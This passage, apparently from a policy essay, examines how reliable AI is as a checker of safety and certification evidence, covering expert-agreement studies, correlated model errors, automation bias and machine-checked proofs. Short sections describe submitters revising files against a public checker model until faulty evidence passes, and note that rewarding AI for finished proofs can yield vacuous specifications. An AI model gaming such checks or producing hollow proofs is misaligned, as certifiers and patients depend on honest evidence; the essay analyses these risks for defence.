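The requirement that a person make every decision depends more on circumstances. It is justified as long as certifiers cannot show that an AI recognises inadequate evidence reliably enough, or cannot explain its decisions to those affected. The next section examines the evidence on reliability. If AI improved enough, a standard could let it decide a narrow class of cases, with a named person accountable for authorising its use and for the limits on that use. It would be reasonable to start with the examination that has a fixed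 pass mark rather than with a new kind of medical software, where the certifier has to judge whether the manufacturer asked the right questions as well as whether it answered them.

Suspensions may deserve different treatment from approvals. Suppose a monitoring tool detected that hospitals were running a version of the scan reader that nobody had assessed. Suspending the certificate automatically could protect patients while a person investigated, but a false alarm might deprive hospitals of software they needed. The final draft of ISO/IEC 17024 includes suspension among the decisions a certifier may not delegate, and UKAS and DAkkS make no exception for urgent cases. A certifier can reduce the delay by having the tool alert an on-call person with the authority to suspend.

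The present rule also protects the last steps of conformity assessment more than the early ones. AI may help to choose the sample, read the file and assemble the evidence if the certifier controls the tool properly. At PIP, the failure occurred in those early steps, and anyone reviewing the resulting file could have concluded in good faith that the company complied. A certifier that uses AI for selection therefore needs someone with the time and authority to ask for evidence that neither the manufacturer nor the AI has put forward.

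## How reliable AI is as a checker of safety evidence

Deciding who answers for an AI reviewer does not settle how much checking it should do, because a certification company can take full responsibility for its certificates and still issue bad ones. UKAS and DAkkS require people to make the final decision, but AI already does some of the reading behind those decisions, and the FAA hopes it will eventually review whole safety assessments. How safe this is depends on which defects AI misses and whether anyone else would catch them.

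### How closely AI agrees with expert reviewers

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as reviewers of safety cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers turned established review criteria into formal rules and used these to write the models' instructions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real weaknesses, but they sometimes invented others or made comments too general to act on, and the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The study rated how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, but a review can do well on all three and still miss the most dangerous gap in the argument.

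In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task closer to a notified body's work. They had a model write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and steered two-thirds of the extracts towards breaking a particular article of the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training scored each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models then scored the same extracts.

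Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median score and was within one point of it on all but seven extracts. Its agreement was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's o3 mini came last with 0.624. It was more lenient than the experts, which is the more dangerous error, on 54.2% of the extracts and stricter on 1.7%. A certifier could not correct this just by telling the model to be strict. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but did worse on every other measure of agreement.

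Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. But the test was easier than real certification, because the researchers had written the faults into the extracts. Even a careful reader of PIP's design file could not have discovered the industrial silicone, because the file did not mention it.

### How reliable human reviewers are

The legal experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. One expert was consistently severe and another consistently generous. For one credit-scoring system, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. The experts disagreed most about the articles on data and on accuracy, which cover data adequacy and model validation. Because of this disagreement, the expert scores that the researchers used to grade the models were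 themselves uncertain. The 0.651 figure is not directly comparable with Gemini's 0.863, because the two statistics differ and Gemini's compares it with the experts' median, which reduces the effect of any one expert's quirks.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts showed little agreement about the quality of AI-written objections to a safety case. Yu and colleagues explain that safety cases are hard to review because they can be long and reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do. The safety case for an air traffic control system, for example, can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Some reviewers end up commenting mainly on the presentation.

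Error rates are easier to establish in software verification, where reviewers must judge whether a *specification* (an exact mathematical statement of what a program should do) matches a description in ordinary language. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) had the model GPT-5.3-Codex judge 527 specifications it had written for programming puzzles. Tests on concrete cases found 191 of them faulty. The model accepted 49 of the faulty specifications (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 good ones (8%). The check therefore reduced the share of faulty specifications from 36% of the original 527 to 14% of the 359 accepted.

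Human reviewers have done worse than AI, though on a different test set. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) re-examined CLEVER, a test set for AI-written programs, and found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, although its developers had accepted every one. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in difficulty and some of the 80 depend on a debatable reading of the task. But the audit used three AI systems, which helped to find mistakes that specialists had missed. That is a good reason to add an AI reviewer, but whether it can replace a human one depends on how often the two would miss the same mistakes.

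### When two checks miss the same defects

Suppose a product file contains 1,000 defects. A first check misses 10% of them, and so does a second. The share that passes both is:

share the first check misses × share of those that the second check also misses

If two checks each miss 10% of defects, 100 of every 1,000 defects pass the first check. If the checks' errors are independent, the second check misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all defects pass both. If the errors are correlated and the second check misses 60 of the 100, 6% pass both.

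The second check misses 100 defects in 1,000 either way. In the worse case, these are 60 of the 100 that the first check missed and 40 of the 900 that it caught. A certifier that validated the two checks separately would find that each catches 90% of defects and would expect only 1% to get through both, when in fact 6% would. A cheaper second check that missed 30% of defects, but independently of the first, would let only 3% through. A certifier choosing a second reviewer should therefore consider whether it misses different defects from the first, as well as how accurate it is.

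Language models' errors tend not to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. This suggests that buying two leading models may add less protection than their scores imply, though the study's measure differs from the 60% in the example, which concerns how often both checks fail. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve, after correcting for accuracy.

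Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised models built to mark work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. The paper could not establish why, and some of the shared errors may reflect disagreement among the human markers.

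An AI judge can also favour work that resembles its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to the judges' own. If a manufacturer drafts its safety case with the same model that the certifier uses to review it, the manufacturer could get an undeserved advantage. *Verus-SpecGym* cannot show how large this effect is because no second model judged the same specifications.

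An AI checker can also copy an error from the product it is checking. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that three models wrote for faulty programs. Some programs passed a check against their specifications despite the fault. In more than half of these cases (82% for GPT-5.5), the model had copied the error from the code into the specification; in the rest, the specification was too weak to catch the fault. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) warns of the same danger when one AI agent writes both a program and its tests, since both can contain the same wrong assumption. A certifier can reduce this risk by having reviewers derive their tests from the requirements before they see the manufacturer's design.

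Certifiers can also measure the overlap by planting known defects in files and counting how many pass both checks. A precise estimate requires many defects. If the first check missed 10% of 200 planted defects, only 20 would be left for testing the second. If the second missed 12 of those, its estimated miss rate on defects that the first had missed would be 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Planted defects also cannot show how either check handles a fault that nobody has thought of.

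### Evidence written to pass the check

If a certifier uses a publicly available model to check safety files, a manufacturer can run the same model privately and revise its file until it passes. Manufacturers have always written with the assessor in mind, but they cannot ask a human assessor to read a thousand drafts. Suppose a faulty file has a 26% chance of passing one review, the rate at which the model in *Verus-SpecGym* accepted faulty specifications. If attempts were independent, more than three-quarters of faulty files would pass within five attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, since a model may reject the same flaw every time, but the manufacturer could also use the model's comments to decide what to reword.

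AI can produce misleading evidence without anyone intending it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that when researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement, Claude produced essentially a textbook version from the appendix of a research paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the software. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in concluding that experts are still necessary, but the result comes from a separate research team.

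A certifier can defend itself by keeping its instructions and reference cases private, limiting resubmissions and choosing its own samples of the underlying data. Choosing its own samples matters most, because a manufacturer can reword a description of its training scans far more easily than it can invent the scans.

### When people see the AI's answer first

A human reviewer is a useful second check only if the reviewer does not repeat the AI's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two ways automation bias can undermine this check. The reviewer may follow wrong advice (an *error of commission*) or miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an *error of omission*). Omission is probably the greater danger in certification, where a reviewer with a few hours for a long file may never open the pages the AI passed.

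*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

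The mammogram figures illustrate how such deference could affect the earlier example, although reviewing safety files is a different task. If an AI missed 10% of defects and the reviewer then went wrong on 80% of those, as the inexperienced readers did, 8% of all defects would get past both. With very experienced reviewers, the figure would be about 5.5%. Either way, adding a reviewer would help far less than if the reviewer's errors were independent of the AI's, in which case only 1% would get through.

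The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A certifier's staff have a similar temptation, because accepting a file is much less work than asking a manufacturer for missing data.

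*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the three studies of experts doing work like their own, and all four studies that found no bias had tested experts on suitable tasks. The radiologists are a partial exception, since they were experts on a familiar task and still followed bad advice, though no patient depended on their answers. A certifier cannot infer from these studies how susceptible its own reviewers are, so it would have to test them with planted errors.

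A certifier can cheaply change the order in which its staff and an AI assess evidence. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports better accuracy when a person and an AI judge a case separately and a rule combines their answers. One such rule accepts an answer if both agree and sends the case to a second person if they do not. This approach takes more staff time than reading an AI's summary, so it would reduce the savings that make AI attractive to certifiers.

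According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance on its answers, but they reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An AI that gives a page number for each claim makes the claims easy to check, but the page numbers don't help a reviewer notice that the manufacturer left out a group of patients.

Replacing the person with another AI might not remove the bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* found in a pilot test that AI agents deferred more to false findings attributed to some sources than to others.

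### Proofs that a small program can check

Machine-checked proofs largely avoid these problems, because an AI can do nearly all the work without anyone having to trust it.

This is possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, no matter who found the numbers or how.

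Formal verification applies the same idea to software. Someone writes a specification, for example that a program never reads memory outside its allotment, in a language with an exact meaning. An AI then writes a proof, in small steps, that the program meets the specification. A short program called a *kernel* checks each step against a fixed list of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The kernel always gives the same result for the same proof, and persuasive wording has no effect on it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model's hallucinations therefore do no harm, because the kernel rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

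Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Experts spent years on the proofs for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

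The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that run a library on many generated inputs to detect crashes. Fuzzing can only show that the inputs tested were harmless. The project turned the tests' expected outcome into a property of the compiled program, and Claude proved that the property holds for every input up to a size limit. The kernel of Rocq, a proof system, checked the proofs.

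| | What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, compiled for RISC-V processors | Other functions of the libraries and other processors |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Behaviour | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Wrong results that cause none of these |
| Setting | One thread, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux | Several threads, and any difference between the model and real Linux |

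Claude also found and patched bugs during the work, including some that had gone undetected for years. If it patched a library, the proof applies only to the patched version, so a company still running the old version cannot rely on it.

The open question about behaviour matters because a library could satisfy the property and still decode a head scan as a mirror image, with left and right swapped. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults "logic bugs", in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

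### Who checks the checker?

If an AI checks the evidence, someone has to validate the AI, and someone has to check that the validation was sound. Human certification has the same chain of checks, with accreditation bodies checking certifiers. In practice, the chain ends when people accept a body's record and procedures as good enough. For an AI reviewer, the obvious place to end it is a set of reference cases with known answers, but the disagreement among Marino's experts shows how hard it can be to agree on those answers.

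Proof checking can stop the regress much more convincingly, because the part that people must trust is small. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because the proof checker's kernel checks them. People do need to examine the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions on which the proof rests.

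The kernel could contain a bug, but engineers can check it too. According to Lean (2026), the project behind another proof system, anyone can write a new kernel for that system and submit it for comparison with the others. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Kernels written separately in different languages are more independent of each other than two language models are. Comparing them still cannot reveal an error in the specification, because every kernel would check the proof against the same specification.

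### What people still have to decide

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what people must trust in its own results: the kernel that checks the proofs, the tools that translate the code into mathematics, and the specification, which needs careful human review. People do not need to trust the proofs themselves, but they do have to decide whether the project proved the right properties. For example, its proofs do not rule out that the software leaks secrets through the time it takes to run.

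A valid proof can be useless if the specification is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers asked an AI tool to formalise the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct result is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The tool added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Rewarding an AI for completing proofs can encourage it to produce statements like this, and a kernel would accept the proof.

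A specification can also match the developer's intent and still be dangerous. For example, a proof that MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, met Boeing's specification would not have revealed that the specified design was unsafe.

Many AI systems also have purposes that nobody can fully specify. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares such software to a car seat, which has guidelines and preferences but no mathematical formula. Proving that a pedestrian detector "recognises pedestrians" would likewise require defining exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The definition would have to include people in wheelchairs and children behind parked cars, but exclude figures on posters. A developer who could write it would have little need to train a network. The box overlap that the SMIRK team measured was only a substitute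 for such a definition.

Engineers can prove narrower properties. For example, they might prove that brightening a particular photograph by up to 5% never changes the detector's answer. That proof covers every image in that range, but it does not show that the original answer was right or that the detector will work on a photograph taken in snow. They could also prove that whenever the radar reports an imminent collision and the network reports a pedestrian, the car sends a braking command within a tenth of a second. This guarantee would be valuable, since Uber's software in Tempe delayed its response by design, but it applies only if the network detects the pedestrian.

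To assess the network itself, a certifier still has to rely on data, tests and results from the road, and on a human decision about how many misses are tolerable. An AI could calculate whether SMIRK's detector stayed within its 7% limit for missed pedestrians, and a kernel could check the arithmetic. But people who might cross in front of the car can reasonably expect to know who chose that limit and why.
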